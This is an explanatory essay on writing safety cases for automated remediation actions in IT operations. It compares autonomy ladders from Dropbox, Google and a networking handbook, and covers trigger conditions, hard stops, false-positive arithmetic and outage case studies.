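# Safety cases for promoting automated systems through stages of autonomy

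## Automated actions, safety cases and stages of autonomy

An automated action is a change that software can make to a live system by itself, such as restarting a server or isolating a computer from the network. Organisations that run large computer systems rarely let software take such actions alone from the first day. A person approves each one for a while, and the owners eventually have to decide whether they can drop the approval. They can base that decision on a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. The owners write a safety case for each kind of action and use it to decide when to reduce human supervision of that kind of action and when to restore it.

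Dropbox, the file-storage company, went through this transition in the mid-2010s. In *Bridging the Safety Gap from Scripts to Full Auto-Remediation*, a talk at an engineering conference in Dublin in July 2016, David Mah described Naoru, a platform he had built at Dropbox for risky maintenance work. His slides list rebooting servers, replacing hardware and reformatting hard drives as "Scary Tasks". Tools for such work typically developed in stages. Engineers first found and fixed each fault by hand, then alerts found the faults, and later somebody wrote a script for the repair. The obvious next step was to let the alert start the script. Mah called that prospect "terrifying", because a job that runs at every alert has no equivalent of an operator's sense of danger. Dropbox therefore added an intermediate step called "Human Authorized Execution", in which the tool found the problem and chose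 the repair, and a person audited the choice before anything ran.

Mah's slides show two versions of the approval prompt. The first has a line about a pending kernel upgrade (the kernel is the core of the operating system), a line explaining that the upgrade needs a reboot, the command with the name of the machine, and the question "May this run?" This gives an engineer very little information for deciding. The next slide has the question the engineer is trying to answer, "Why should I NOT run this?", and the slide after that has the reply, "We can automate that query".

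The engineer might hesitate because another machine in the same group may already be down, or because a colleague may have rebooted its neighbour a minute ago. The monitoring data already shows whether either has happened, so the team turns each doubt into a check that runs before every reboot and postpones the reboot if it fails. The second version of the prompt identifies the machine as a member of a ZooKeeper cluster, a group of servers that keeps shared settings consistent for other programs. Before the question, it lists two reasons under the words "This is safe because": a limit on how often such reboots may happen and a check on how many members are available.

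An approver who sees reasons can dispute them, and a refusal tends to expose a missing check that the team can then write. Mah says this is how Dropbox overcame its discomfort and came to run some scripts without approval. The slides give no counts of runs, refusals or failures, so the evidence that the method is workable is one team's testimony. The method is also limited because a doubt can become a check only after somebody puts it into words, and experienced operators sense some dangers that nobody has yet put into words.

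### Claim, argument and evidence

A simplified version of the ZooKeeper reboot, called the restart example here, shows what an argument for an automated action has to cover. Five servers form a cluster that keeps working as long as three of them do. Software watches the servers and may restart one that has stopped responding. If that server really is dead, restarting it can do little harm, because it was contributing nothing. But if another server is down for maintenance and the software mistakes a busy server for a dead one, the restart takes the cluster from four working servers to three, and the next fault of any kind stops it.

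Naoru's second prompt was close to a small safety case. It made a claim (this reboot is safe) and cited evidence for it (the limit and the check). The engineer knew the reasoning that connects the two, that a cluster of this size can spare one member at a time, but did not write it down. In a full safety case, the owners write down that reasoning. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, adopts a common definition of a safety case: a structured argument, supported by evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case that a system is safe to use for a stated purpose in a stated operating environment.

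In the restart example, the claim might be that letting software restart one unresponsive server in this cluster without prior approval poses an acceptable risk to the service. The evidence would include test results, logs of past restarts and the configuration that enforces the limits. The argument explains why this evidence supports the claim, and a reader who disagrees can point to the step that fails.

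A safety claim has to cover the operating environment. Hawkins and colleagues split the claim that an autonomous system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life into two parts, that the system is safe inside its defined operating context and that it remains safe outside it. They also require separate arguments for the inputs to the case, for instance that the context is defined well enough and that the list of hazardous scenarios is complete. In the restart example, the owners must therefore say what the software does when someone enlarges the cluster to seven servers, or when the monitoring itself goes down.

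The York guidance was written with whole systems in mind, such as self-driving vehicles and medical devices, but an operations team needs an argument about one kind of repair. It also covers only developers' work before deployment, whereas an automated action usually gains or loses autonomy while the system is running. The guidance's definition and the structure of its argument still apply well here, but a team needs another source for the procedure that keeps the argument true in operation.

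Operations teams already write several documents that look like safety cases but serve a different purpose. One is the runbook, which *Operations Automation*, a chapter of the online Network Automation Handbook, defines as a structured procedure for troubleshooting and resolving a known type of incident. The runbook for the restart example contains the steps for restarting the server, but little about why software may do so unsupervised.

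The handbook's *Auto-Remediation Risk Register* is a template for recording what software is authorised to do about each type of network fault. Each entry lists a permitted action, a tier of automation and hard stops, which are conditions that forbid the action even when the fault is clearly present. One entry covers the loss of a single session of BGP, the protocol networks use to tell each other which routes they can reach. Software may clear that session without human approval unless several sessions are down at once or this one has been down for more than 30 minutes. An auditor can see from the entry exactly what management allowed. The template has a short notes column for the reasons, but it is empty in this entry.

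Finally, a test report records what happened under test. If a server came back after all fifty restarts in a practice environment, that is good evidence, but someone still has to argue that the practice environment resembles the live one in the respects that matter. All three documents can serve as material for a safety case, and a team that has them has done much of the work.

### Five questions for each kind of action

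Owners judge automated actions by action class, a group of actions with the same trigger, operation and scope. Restarting one unresponsive server in the cluster and restarting all five belong to different classes, even if the commands look similar. The safety case for each class has five parts.

The trigger condition is the exact observed state in which the action may run, together with the action's hard stops. A false positive occurs when the monitoring reports that state but nothing warrants the action. The owners have to know how often this happens and what the action then does. The worst-case impact is the greatest harm the action could do within the limits the system enforces, including if it repeats or fires many times at once. The reversal procedure is the tested set of steps that restores the earlier state or, if that is impossible, repairs the harm. Through self-monitoring, the automation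 checks whether it or its last action has failed and, if so, stops or hands over to a person.

In the restart example, the owners would write down how long a server must be silent before it counts as unresponsive, and how often a busy server is mistaken for an unresponsive one. They would also write down what happens if the alarm goes off for all five servers at once, how the software detects that a server has not come back, and what to do with that server.

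These five headings are a synthesis. No published standard appears to prescribe exactly this set, but each heading has precedents in documents engineers have written for this kind of work. Besides Mah's slides and the handbook's templates, two documents from 2026 are especially relevant.

*AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google is handing parts of its site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running, to AI agents. Its main example is AI Operator, an agent that investigates alerts and selects a repair but cannot carry it out directly. A separate control system, which follows fixed rules regardless of the agent's reasoning, checks each request and performs it. The paper is Google's account of its own practice and gives more detail on architecture than on results.

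Smith and Pai (2026), in *Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management*, propose thirteen principles for software that consults a large language model about a fault in a router or switch and then repairs the fault itself (the document's header prints the second surname as Palin). The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It is not a standard, and the task force's tracker lists it as an individual draft without a publication stream, so no group within the organisation has taken it up. Its two stated expiry dates, 29 August and 25 September 2026, have passed, and no revision seems to have followed the first version of March 2026. The draft excludes conventional rule-driven automation, so it would not govern the restart example, where a fixed rule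 starts the restart. It is useful as a detailed list of what two network engineers thought was needed when software uses a language model to repair faults.

The table sets the five parts against the five documents.

| Part | Mah | Papapanagiotou and colleagues | *Auto-Remediation Risk Register* | *Incident Response Runbook Template* | Smith and Pai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger condition | Reason for the action, with checks that can postpone it | Well-defined scenarios; the action must target an open incident | Scenario and hard stops | Alert conditions, preconditions and hard stops | Departure from a learned baseline, with conditions that block action |
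| False positives | Re-test of one kind of alert; no rate | Precision and recall for the agent's repairs, with no entry per action | No column; a clean trial period before unsupervised use | A field for the rate (low, medium or high) and its causes | No rate; records of every detection decision |
| Worst-case impact | Limits, without a statement of harm | Prediction of the reach of each action before it runs | No column; risk enters through the tier | No field for harm from the action itself | Risk class, rate limits and a single target per action |
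| Reversal procedure | None | Rollback among the abilities of the highest level | Reversibility as a condition of unsupervised use; no steps | A field for rollback | Snapshot before the action, automatic rollback after it |
| Self-monitoring | None | Check on the result; handover to a person | Verification in some entries | Verification, and escalation if it fails | Verification; no repairs when the agent's own components fail |

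None of these has all five parts as separate entries for each action. The handbook's *Incident Response Runbook Template* comes closest, with four. An engineer who fills it in has to define the alert, rate its false positives and name their causes, list the hard stops, describe how to verify the repair and explain how to undo it. The template has no entry for the worst the action could do. The impact estimate it requires for the person who approves a proposed repair is the "Estimated impact if not actioned", which covers only the effect of doing nothing. An approver who has that estimate, but none of the harm the repair could do, will probably lean towards approving.

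Smith and Pai start from the opposite presumption. They reason that a missed repair generally does less harm than a wrong one, since the fault just continues until a person responds, so they require software that is uncertain to do nothing and call for help. Their draft is the strongest of the five on reversal and self-monitoring. It also rates every action as low risk if it has no lasting effect, medium if the effect is temporary but recoverable, and high if the effect is significant or permanent. These ratings help to rank actions, but the owner of a five-server cluster could not tell from them that restarting a third server at the same time as two others would stop the service.

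### Four stages, and how other ladders compare

An action class passes through at most four stages. At the observe stage, the software only records what it would have done. At the propose stage, it recommends an action and a person carries it out. At the approve stage, it acts after a person approves, and at the unsupervised stage, it acts without prior approval. Promotion moves an action class to a stage with less human supervision, and demotion moves it back to one with more.

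In the restart example, software at the observing stage logs at 03:12 that it would have restarted the fourth server, and the next morning engineers compare the entry with what was actually wrong. At the proposing stage, the software wakes an engineer, who reads the recommendation and types the command. At the approval stage, the engineer approves the restart and the software runs the command. At the unsupervised stage, the software restarts the server without approval, and the engineer reads about it the next morning.

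Stages of autonomy apply to classes of action, so the same program can be at different stages for different actions. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator needs a person to approve critical operations but already acts alone on minor incidents. Smith and Pai describe software that achieves a similar effect through its settings. It is delivered with repairs switched off and a trial mode switched on, and an operator has to change both before it can change anything. Even then, any action above a risk ceiling chosen by the operator needs approval.

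Other sources define their own stages of autonomy. Naoru's stages use the fewest concepts because they simply follow the history of a tool. Google has five levels, L0 to L4, which divide the work into monitoring, investigating, approving, carrying out the change, and directing a multi-step repair. The handbook has four tiers.

| Stage | Naoru (Mah) | Google (Papapanagiotou and colleagues) | Handbook (*Auto-Remediation Risk Register*) |
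|---|---|---|---|
| Before any stage | Manual debugging and manual fix; alert and manual fix | L0, manual | No tier |
| Observe | No such step | No such level | Tier 3, alert only (nearest match) |
| Propose | Alert and script to fix (nearest match) | L1, assisted | Tier 2, propose (in part) |
| Approve | Alert and human-authorised script | L2, partial autonomy | Tier 2, propose and require approval |
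| Unsupervised | Alert and script that runs automatically | L3, high autonomy; L4, full autonomy | Tier 1, remediate without approval |
| Outside the stages | No such step | No such level | Tier 4, never automate |

The handbook's tiers and Google's levels are numbered in opposite directions. Tier 1 in the handbook is the most independent setting, while L1 at Google leaves both the decision and the command to a person, so two engineers who agree to put an action "at level one" may mean different things. The paper is also slightly inconsistent about L0, Google's lowest level, since its table shows monitoring as automated but its text describes all activities at that level as human.

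The observe stage matches none of these schemes well. Naoru's history has no period in which the tool silently recorded the actions it would have taken. At L1, Google's software already shows its hypothesis to the engineer on duty, who may act on it. A record of agreement between them is then worth less, because the engineer has seen the software's answer. The handbook's Tier 3 comes nearer, and the register describes the route from Tier 3 to Tier 1 as observing, proposing and then acting. *Auto-Healing Networks*, another chapter of the handbook, has all new automation start at Tier 3. But an alert shows only that the software detected something, and it contains no intended action for anyone to check. The register closes this gap with a separate trial run in the live network before an action reaches Tier 1.

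Tier 3 is hard to read as a stage because it also includes faults that will never leave it. The register places power supply failure there, for example, and that entry will never move because someone has to replace the part. A Tier 3 fault may therefore be on its way to automation or may stay in Tier 3 permanently, and the tier number does not show which. Tier 4 bars automation and has no counterpart in the other ladders. It covers, for example, device firmware upgrades and the removal of security rules. The register describes these exclusions as permanent, but allows the owner of the automation programme and the head of security to lift one jointly.

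Tier 2 covers two stages. Its name suggests software that only recommends a change, which someone then carries out by hand, but in the examples in *Operations Automation* the software prepares the whole change as a request for an engineer to approve, which is much closer to Naoru's prompt. The difference matters because an engineer who types the commands has more chance to notice something odd than one who clicks a button.

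L3 and L4, at the top of Google's ladder, are both unsupervised in the sense used here, and they differ in what the software does rather than in approval. At L3 it acts alone on bounded, well-defined scenarios. At L4 it plans several steps, monitors their effects, tries alternatives and undoes what went wrong. L4 gives the software much more autonomy, because its owners cannot list in advance the sequences of steps it might take. A safety case for an action class suits L3 fairly well, but it is less clear what the action class would be at L4.

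The step from L1 to L2 changes who carries out the repair, but a person still approves it first. The step from L2 to L3 removes that approval, and with it the last chance for someone to catch a problem that no check covers. People are often notified at L3, so they can respond to a mistake but not prevent it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this "a critical step" and ask for substantially more rigour there than at the earlier steps, in proportion to the risk of unsupervised action.

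They also give L2 two uses. It can be a short period in which people learn to trust the safety checks, or a fallback for a single request, which the control system sends to a person when it rates the current risk as too high. An action class at L3 may therefore still produce approval prompts. The stage sets the minimum supervision the owners accept, and a particular action can receive more.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on automated operations. It distinguishes between what a system can do, what it has the authority to do, and what evidence supports that authority. It classifies systems by the behaviour that researchers evaluated rather than the autonomy that designers intended. Of 22 systems built on language models, 14 only advise a person and six investigate with read-only access. The other two can change the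 system they look after, within narrow limits, but the survey found no controlled comparison of outcomes in live operation for either.

The survey covers language-model systems in the research literature, so it does not count scripts like those Dropbox was running in 2016. Google's paper reports that two of its diagnostic aids cut the time to mitigate an incident, one by 10% and the other by roughly 44%, but people still made the decisions in both cases. It also reports that AI Operator handled thousands of incidents, but gives no error rate for the repairs the agent made alone.

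## Trigger conditions

A rule such as "if the server stops answering, restart it" merges four things that can go wrong separately into one condition. The symptom is what the monitoring observed, here that the server did not answer. The diagnosis is the cause inferred from the symptom, for example that the operating system has hung. Preconditions are facts that must hold before the software acts on the diagnosis, such as that no neighbouring server is restarting. If a precondition fails, the software waits and checks again. Hard stops are conditions that forbid the action. When one applies, the software calls a person instead.

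The short rule states only the symptom, that the server is silent, and omits the assumed diagnosis, that the server is dead. A colleague who thinks a silent server is more often busy than dead therefore has no written diagnosis to dispute.

### From symptom to diagnosis

Mah shows how Naoru, the Dropbox repair platform, handled an alert that a server was unreachable over SSH, the usual protocol for remote login. Naoru first tried SSH again and did nothing if it worked. If that failed, it checked the server's history and removed the server from service if it had needed repeated reboots. Otherwise it opened the server's out-of-band console, a management connection that works even when the operating system does not. Naoru rebooted the server if the console did not respond or reported a soft lockup, meaning a processor had been stuck in the kernel for too long. If the console showed the initramfs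 shell, a minimal environment in which Linux can stop when it fails to mount its main disk, Naoru removed the server from service, presumably because another reboot would lead back to the same shell.

The same alert can therefore lead to no action, a reboot or removal, depending on what Naoru finds. The order of the checks also matters, because if the console check came before the history check, Naoru would keep rebooting a server that locks up every day.

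The rules also give no instruction for a console that shows an ordinary login prompt, which would suggest that the server is running and the network or the SSH service is at fault. A silent console is ambiguous, because the management hardware may have failed while the server kept working.

Naoru's diagnosis rules cover one machine. A separate set of checks covers the rest of the group. These checks run after the diagnosis and can postpone the repair. Because the two are separate, a team can add a check to every kind of reboot without editing each diagnosis, and can see whether a repair was refused because the fault was uncertain or because the timing was bad.

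### Hard stops and simultaneous faults

The handbook's repair for a lost BGP session has all four parts, spread over two documents. The symptom is one session down, and the implied diagnosis is a passing disturbance. In *Operations Automation*, the software checks that the network interface is still up and waits 90 seconds, long enough for the protocol's own timer to expire, before it tries to reset the session. The *Auto-Remediation Risk Register* lists the hard stops, which are a long outage or several sessions down at once. When several sessions are down, a separate entry allows the software only to page an engineer, because the pattern "may indicate upstream or hardware issue".

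The number of sessions that fail together changes the likely cause. Suppose that each of twenty sessions fails by itself once in a hundred days, and that a switch carrying all twenty fails once in five years. Two sessions would then fail independently within the same minute about once in two hundred years. If two or more do drop in the same minute, a switch failure is roughly forty times more likely than coincidence. These figures are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever independent faults are rare and short. Resetting the twenty sessions would not fix a broken switch, and it would add work for the devices around it.

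The handbook also recommends grouping related alerts, so that a failed switch produces one incident instead of twenty. This helps the engineer on duty, but it could keep the hard stop from triggering, because repair software that reads the grouped incident may count only one fault. The software has to count failed sessions in the ungrouped monitoring data instead.

Other hard stops in the risk register depend on recent changes or on the equipment's role. Software may not propose restarting the OSPF routing process if the network's layout changed in the last four hours, or propose disabling an unstable interface in the network core. The entry for clocks that have drifted more than five seconds has no hard stops, although the register requires explicit ones for every action that runs without approval. If many clocks drift together, the time server may be wrong, and resynchronising would spread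 its error.

The Internet-Draft *Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management* forbids all repairs while a network is converging, meaning its routers are recalculating routes after a change. It treats a network as converging when two or more critical anomalies appear in the same round of data collection, in measurements such as BGP session changes, route recalculations and bursts of updates to the forwarding table. Meanwhile, the software keeps monitoring and alerts a person. The draft's reason, which differs from the handbook's, is that routing protocols repair many faults themselves, and a change made halfway through can interfere with the repair and amplify the instability.

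The threshold of two is only a recommended default, and it could cause both missed and false triggers. Two related faults a second apart may fall into different collection rounds and so not be counted together. A single broken link may meet the threshold, because BGP and BFD, a protocol that detects broken paths quickly, are both on the recommended list and can both report the same break. Operators can change the threshold and the list, and would probably have to tune both against past incidents.

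If all five servers in the restart example appear to stop responding at once, the cause is more likely a fault in the monitoring or the network than five hung operating systems. Restarting the servers would then cause an outage in response to a false alarm.

### Must a trigger always have the same cause?

The risk register allows an action to run without approval only if "the same trigger always has the same root cause". Read literally, this rules out the handbook's own BGP repair, because an overloaded processor, a restart at the other end or a configuration error can each make a session drop while the interface stays up.

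The term "root cause" is loose, as noted in an article on Google's reliability engineering published by USENIX, an association for computing professionals. An outage might have begun when the servers went offline, when somebody changed a rate limit, when a programmer introduced the bug or when a team first automated the maintenance. Engineers choose how far back to trace a failure, so two of them can disagree about whether a trigger has one cause or several.

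A weaker condition keeps most of the benefit. The action should be either right or harmless for every plausible cause of the trigger. Owners can check this by listing the causes and noting what the action would do in each case. Naoru's reboot after a soft lockup may satisfy this condition. A driver bug or a temporary hardware fault can lock up a processor, and a reboot is a reasonable first response to either. The history check catches servers on which reboots keep failing.

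Even the weaker condition rules out acting on a symptom alone when it has many possible causes. When a device becomes unreachable over SSH, the risk register allows only an alert, since the loss of access may be part of a wider management failure. Dropbox automated its response to almost the same symptom by splitting it into narrower cases. This is consistent with the register's rule because Dropbox's system, Naoru, never acted on the SSH alert alone.

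The strict condition also excludes emergency measures that work before anyone knows the cause. In *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, a workshop exercise from MIT and Google, Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026) describe engineers who roll a service back to its previous version when errors coincide with a new release, then look for the fault in the code. The trigger identifies a suspect release, which is enough to choose the action. The weaker condition would allow the rollback if the previous version is still safe to run. According to the exercise, it is not safe if it has a security hole or is no longer compatible with the database.

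An AI agent that infers causes from varied evidence has more trouble meeting the strict condition. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe how AI Operator, Google's repair agent, responds to an alert by testing several hypotheses in parallel, drawing on logs, the state of the system and examples of how experts investigated similar incidents. Two identical alerts can end in different diagnoses and repairs, so the alert fails the strict condition by design. Owners could instead treat the agent's diagnosis as the trigger, but the condition would then hold only as often as the diagnosis is right.

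*Cloud-OpsBench* (Lyu, 2026) tested eleven language models on 754 recorded faults of 57 types in two sample applications. The highest accuracy in finding the root cause was 0.78 on one application and 0.68 on the other. GPT-5 named the correct cause without collecting the evidence needed to confirm it in 33.1% and 29.4% of cases, respectively. Newer models may do better, but even a correct answer is a problem for a safety case if the agent did not confirm it, because the owners then have no observed state to write down as the trigger.

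*CloudIR-Bench* (2026) reports errors that are closer to confusing a symptom with a diagnosis. Language models predicted the causes of incidents from written reports. In one case, the model correctly identified file upload as the affected function but blamed a generic fault in a "backend service, API, or database". The actual cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers. The answer still scored well because the automatic scoring rewarded words it shared with the correct answer. The models had little evidence beyond the reports, so their task was harder than it would be for an agent with access to live systems.

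AI Operator hands over to a person when it cannot find a cause, but this does not help when it identifies the wrong cause. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give an example in which it misdiagnosed an incident and failed to fix it. The control system that executes its repairs checks spare capacity and other actions in progress. These checks cover preconditions and hard stops well, but a permitted repair for the wrong fault can pass all of them.

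One remedy is to let the agent investigate freely but make each unsupervised action depend on a few readings that the control system takes itself. For example, whatever the agent concludes about a server, it can restart the server unsupervised only if the control system sees a lockup on the server's console. This makes the agent less useful, because it can act alone only on causes that its owners foresaw.

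### Drift correction and emergency changes

A trigger can also compare the system with a record of how it should be. The handbook calls that record the source of truth and any departure from it drift. This kind of trigger relies on the unstated assumption that the record is right and the device is wrong. During an emergency the reverse is often true. For example, an engineer may change a router's settings by hand to restore service. If the record still has the old setting, the software reapplies it and the fault returns.

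In *Auto-Healing Networks*, engineers have a fixed time, typically four to eight hours, to enter an emergency change in the record before the software reverts it. The emergency procedure in *Operations Automation* allows 24 hours, so software that enforces the shorter deadline could revert a fix before an engineer following the longer one has recorded it. *Operations Automation* exempts drift that belongs to an open change ticket, but its emergency procedure logs the change in an incident ticket, which the exemption may not cover. The risk register's hard stops for drift don't refer to either kind of ticket. They stop the correction if more than three devices have drifted, the drift affects security rules, or no change window is open.

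The handbook also argues that automatic correction is no more dangerous than planned changes, because both apply the same record through the same tested process. If the record is wrong, the next planned change would install the same error. That is true, but someone chooses when a planned change happens, and an engineer is usually watching, whereas an automatic correction can arrive before the emergency is over.

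Reddit suffered a failure of this kind on 11 August 2016. According to *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11*, a summary of the company's own explanation, engineers were upgrading the ZooKeeper system that held information about the health of their servers. They first switched off the autoscaler, the program that adds and removes servers, because it relied on that information. The package manager, which keeps installed software and its settings as specified, detected a manual change and reversed it. The autoscaler came back on, read the half-migrated data and terminated many healthy servers in 16 seconds. The site was down for an hour and a half and slow for about as long again. (The Register (2016), a technology news site, confirms the date, which the summary gives as 2017, but reports that ZooKeeper itself came back on.)

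Some systems have the opposite default. Thomas and colleagues describe an "anti-stomping mode", in which software that finds a mismatch with its record treats it as an emergency fix and does not overwrite it. They present this as a hazard because an earlier manual change can stop the system from returning to the previous version when an engineer orders it during an outage.

A mismatch alone cannot show whether the device or the record is wrong, so neither default is safe everywhere. The trigger also needs evidence of who made the change. The handbook's emergency procedure already provides some, because engineers must use separate, time-limited credentials that leave a log. A hard stop could forbid correcting any device where someone has used those credentials since the record was last updated. The software covered by the Internet-Draft has a related weakness, because it compares devices with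 a learned baseline of normal behaviour, which an intentional change can make outdated. The draft requires a command for resetting that baseline, but operators have to remember to use it.

### Google's quota incident

The data behind a trigger can be wrong even when the rule and the record are both sound. The USENIX article describes a 2021 case at Google. Google gives internal services quotas of computing resources, and a program called the quota rightsizer reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. The rightsizer received incorrect figures for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it didn't notify anyone that it was pending. The reduction took effect and caused a significant outage.

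The article uses the incident to explain system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that grew out of Nancy Leveson's work at MIT. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when no component breaks. Analysts draw the controller, the actions it can take, the process it acts on and the feedback it receives. They then ask when each action would be unsafe. For example, a reduction by the rightsizer is unsafe if it goes below what the service needs.

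Four kinds of scenario can lead to that outcome. The rightsizer may behave wrongly on correct data, or it may receive wrong data or none. The quota system may fail to receive the rightsizer's instruction, or it may respond wrongly to it. Google's engineers had worked hard on calculating new quotas but understood the feedback less well, although it came from several data collectors and some complicated aggregation. Testing the rightsizer's algorithm would not have found the problem, because the algorithm worked as designed.

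In STPA's terms, the system was in a hazard state during the weeks of waiting. A hazard state is a condition of the whole system that will lead to a loss if circumstances are bad enough, and it can last a long time before anything fails. People had time to act during Google's delay but no information to act on. The 90-second wait before a BGP reset is more useful because the session may recover in the meantime.

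A similar error caused a large public outage in December 2020. SiliconANGLE (2020) quotes Google's report that parts of an old quota system, left in place during a migration, wrongly recorded the usage of its User ID Service as zero. The USENIX article does not name the service in its own example, so it is unclear whether the two accounts describe the same event. A plausibility check could have helped in the 2020 case, since a busy authentication service cannot have zero usage.

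The evidence for STPA comes from people who use it. The USENIX article reports that analyses taking a few engineer-weeks each found hundreds of scenarios, and Thomas and colleagues report finding seven critical design flaws in 26 engineer-hours. Neither compares STPA with another method applied to the same systems. But the part that is useful for a trigger condition is modest and easy to adopt. It consists of asking where each reading comes from and how it could be wrong. Thomas and colleagues suggest several ways, including monitoring that is down, monitoring that watches the wrong component, and artificial test requests that miss the path real users take.

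### The trigger entry for the restart example

The owners of the five-server cluster could write this entry. The numbers are illustrative, and a real team would set them from its own records.

| Part | Condition | If the condition is not met |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | The server has missed six health checks in a row, ten seconds apart, from each of two monitoring machines on separate networks | Do nothing; if only one machine reports the silence, tell an engineer |
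| Diagnosis | The operating system has hung: the management hardware answers, and the console is unresponsive or reports a soft lockup | At a login prompt, call an engineer; at an initramfs shell, propose removal from service, which is a separate action class |
| Preconditions | Every reading is less than 30 seconds old, and no other server in the cluster has restarted in the last five minutes | Wait and start again from the symptom; after ten minutes, call an engineer |
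| Hard stops | The other four servers are working; the cluster has exactly five members; nobody has maintenance or emergency access open on any of them; this server has restarted fewer than twice today | Call an engineer |

Naoru postponed work when too few other servers were available, which suits a kernel upgrade that can wait until the group is healthy. Here the same condition stops the action outright, because waiting does not help a cluster that has already lost two servers.

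The hard stop when one other server is already down is debatable. If the silent server really has hung, three working servers are left, and refusing to restart it leaves the cluster without a spare until an engineer arrives. If it was only busy, a restart takes the cluster from four working servers to three for a few minutes. On those figures alone, the software should probably restart it. However, two failures in a small cluster often share a cause, such as a faulty configuration, and a restart could make the server load it. This argument for stopping is much weaker when planned maintenance explains the missing server, so the owners might relax the rule for announced maintenance once they know how often a busy server passes the other checks.

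## False positives

Even with the trigger entry above, a healthy but busy server may sometimes meet every condition, and the software would restart it unnecessarily. Two easily confused figures describe how often a trigger makes such mistakes. The false positive rate is the share of healthy cases in which the trigger fires, and precision is the share of firings that were warranted. A trigger can have a very low false positive rate and still be wrong most of the times it fires, because healthy cases usually far outnumber faults.

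### The arithmetic of rare faults

Suppose software makes 10,000 checks, and ten of them coincide with a real fault. The trigger detects 99% of faults and fires on 0.5% of healthy cases. It fires correctly about ten times (0.99 × 10 = 9.9) and wrongly about fifty times (0.005 × 9,990 = 49.95), so its precision is about 17% (9.9 ÷ 59.85). An engineer who hears that the trigger is correct in 99.5% of healthy cases would probably not guess that about five out of six firings are mistakes.

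*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works through the same problem for software that detects computer intrusions. It assumes a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, that share falls to 58%. If it catches every intrusion but has a false positive rate of one in 1,000, the share is about 2%. Axelsson estimated these inputs rather than measuring them, but intrusions would have to be a hundred times more common to raise the 2% to two thirds.

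A security officer would probably learn to ignore an alarm that is nearly always false. That habit is dangerous, but it also limits the damage from false alarms, whereas software at the unsupervised stage acts on every one of them.

Security teams often report the share of their alerts that turned out to be false. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) collects several such figures, which range from 80% to 99% and correspond to a precision of 1% to 20%. These figures don't give the false positive rate, which also depends on how many harmless events raised no alert.

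### A second check, and a shared fault

A second check can greatly raise precision. Suppose it also detects 99% of faults, fires on 1% of healthy cases, and makes its errors independently of the first. It confirms 9.8 of the first check's 9.9 correct firings and 0.5 of its 50 false ones. Requiring both checks to fire therefore raises precision to about 95% and still catches 98% of faults.

Calculating with odds gives the same result. Before any check, the odds of a fault are 10 to 9,990. Each check that fires multiplies the odds by its detection rate divided by its false positive rate, which is 198 for the first check and 99 for the second. The odds become roughly 0.2 to 1 after the first check fires and 20 to 1 after the second.

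The multiplication is valid only if the two checks err independently. If both read the same faulty sensor, the second check repeats every error of the first, so all fifty wrong firings remain and precision stays near 17%. Even if the shared sensor causes only one in ten of the wrong firings, about five survive the second check, and precision reaches 64% instead of 95%.

The six missed health checks in the restart example are vulnerable to this problem. If a healthy server missed one check in a hundred at random, it would almost never miss six in a row. But a busy server misses all six for the same reason. The second monitoring machine helps rule out a network fault, but it is checking the same busy server. Only the console can distinguish a busy server from a hung one, so most of the trigger's precision has to come from the console.

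In April 2025, a Microsoft error produced false alerts that locked people out of their accounts. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* describes lockouts at various organisations. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's statement that it had mistakenly logged some users' refresh tokens, which keep a person signed in. When Microsoft invalidated the tokens as a precaution, it inadvertently generated alerts in Entra ID, its login service, that the users' credentials might have leaked. The post's author lost access to an account that morning and checked Microsoft Defender, a separate security product, for more detail. Defender also reported leaked credentials, presumably because it drew on the same alert, so an automated action that required both products to agree would have gone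 ahead.

### Comparing the two harms

A precision of 17% sounds too low to act on, but that depends on what a wrong firing costs. Let *p* be the precision, *W* the harm the action does when it is unwarranted, and *M* the harm it prevents when it is warranted. Acting has the lower expected harm if

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, or equivalently *p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *M*).

The right-hand side of the second form is the break-even precision. At a precision of 17%, acting is worthwhile only if failing to act does about five times as much harm as acting wrongly.

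*M* is usually smaller than it first appears. Software that does not act alone can still alert a person, so *M* covers only the extra harm that occurs before that person responds. This may be ten minutes of an attack in an office with an analyst on duty, or the whole attack at a small company on a Sunday.

The table uses invented figures, in hours of lost work, and assumes that waiting for an analyst loses 20 hours in each case.

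| Action | Harm if unwarranted | Harm of waiting if warranted | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one outside address | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Disable an employee's account | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| Isolate a production machine | 400 | 20 | 95.2% |

The single check, at 17% precision, is good enough for the block but not for the account. The pair of checks is good enough for both, but its exact precision of 95.15% is less than a tenth of a percentage point below what the production machine requires. No team can estimate precision or harm that finely, so the owners should treat such a result as a reason to keep the approval. A safety case that gave only the error rate would not show these differences, because the trigger is the same in every row.

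Waiting is also an option, between acting on an alarm at once and ignoring it. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that a user flagged by even a good detector may still be more likely to be honest than hostile. Acting on every signal then wastes effort on honest users, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless, so the paper proposes policies based on waiting times. Waiting helps when false alarms clear up by themselves, as lost BGP sessions often do, but it is a poor choice against an attacker who needs only two minutes.

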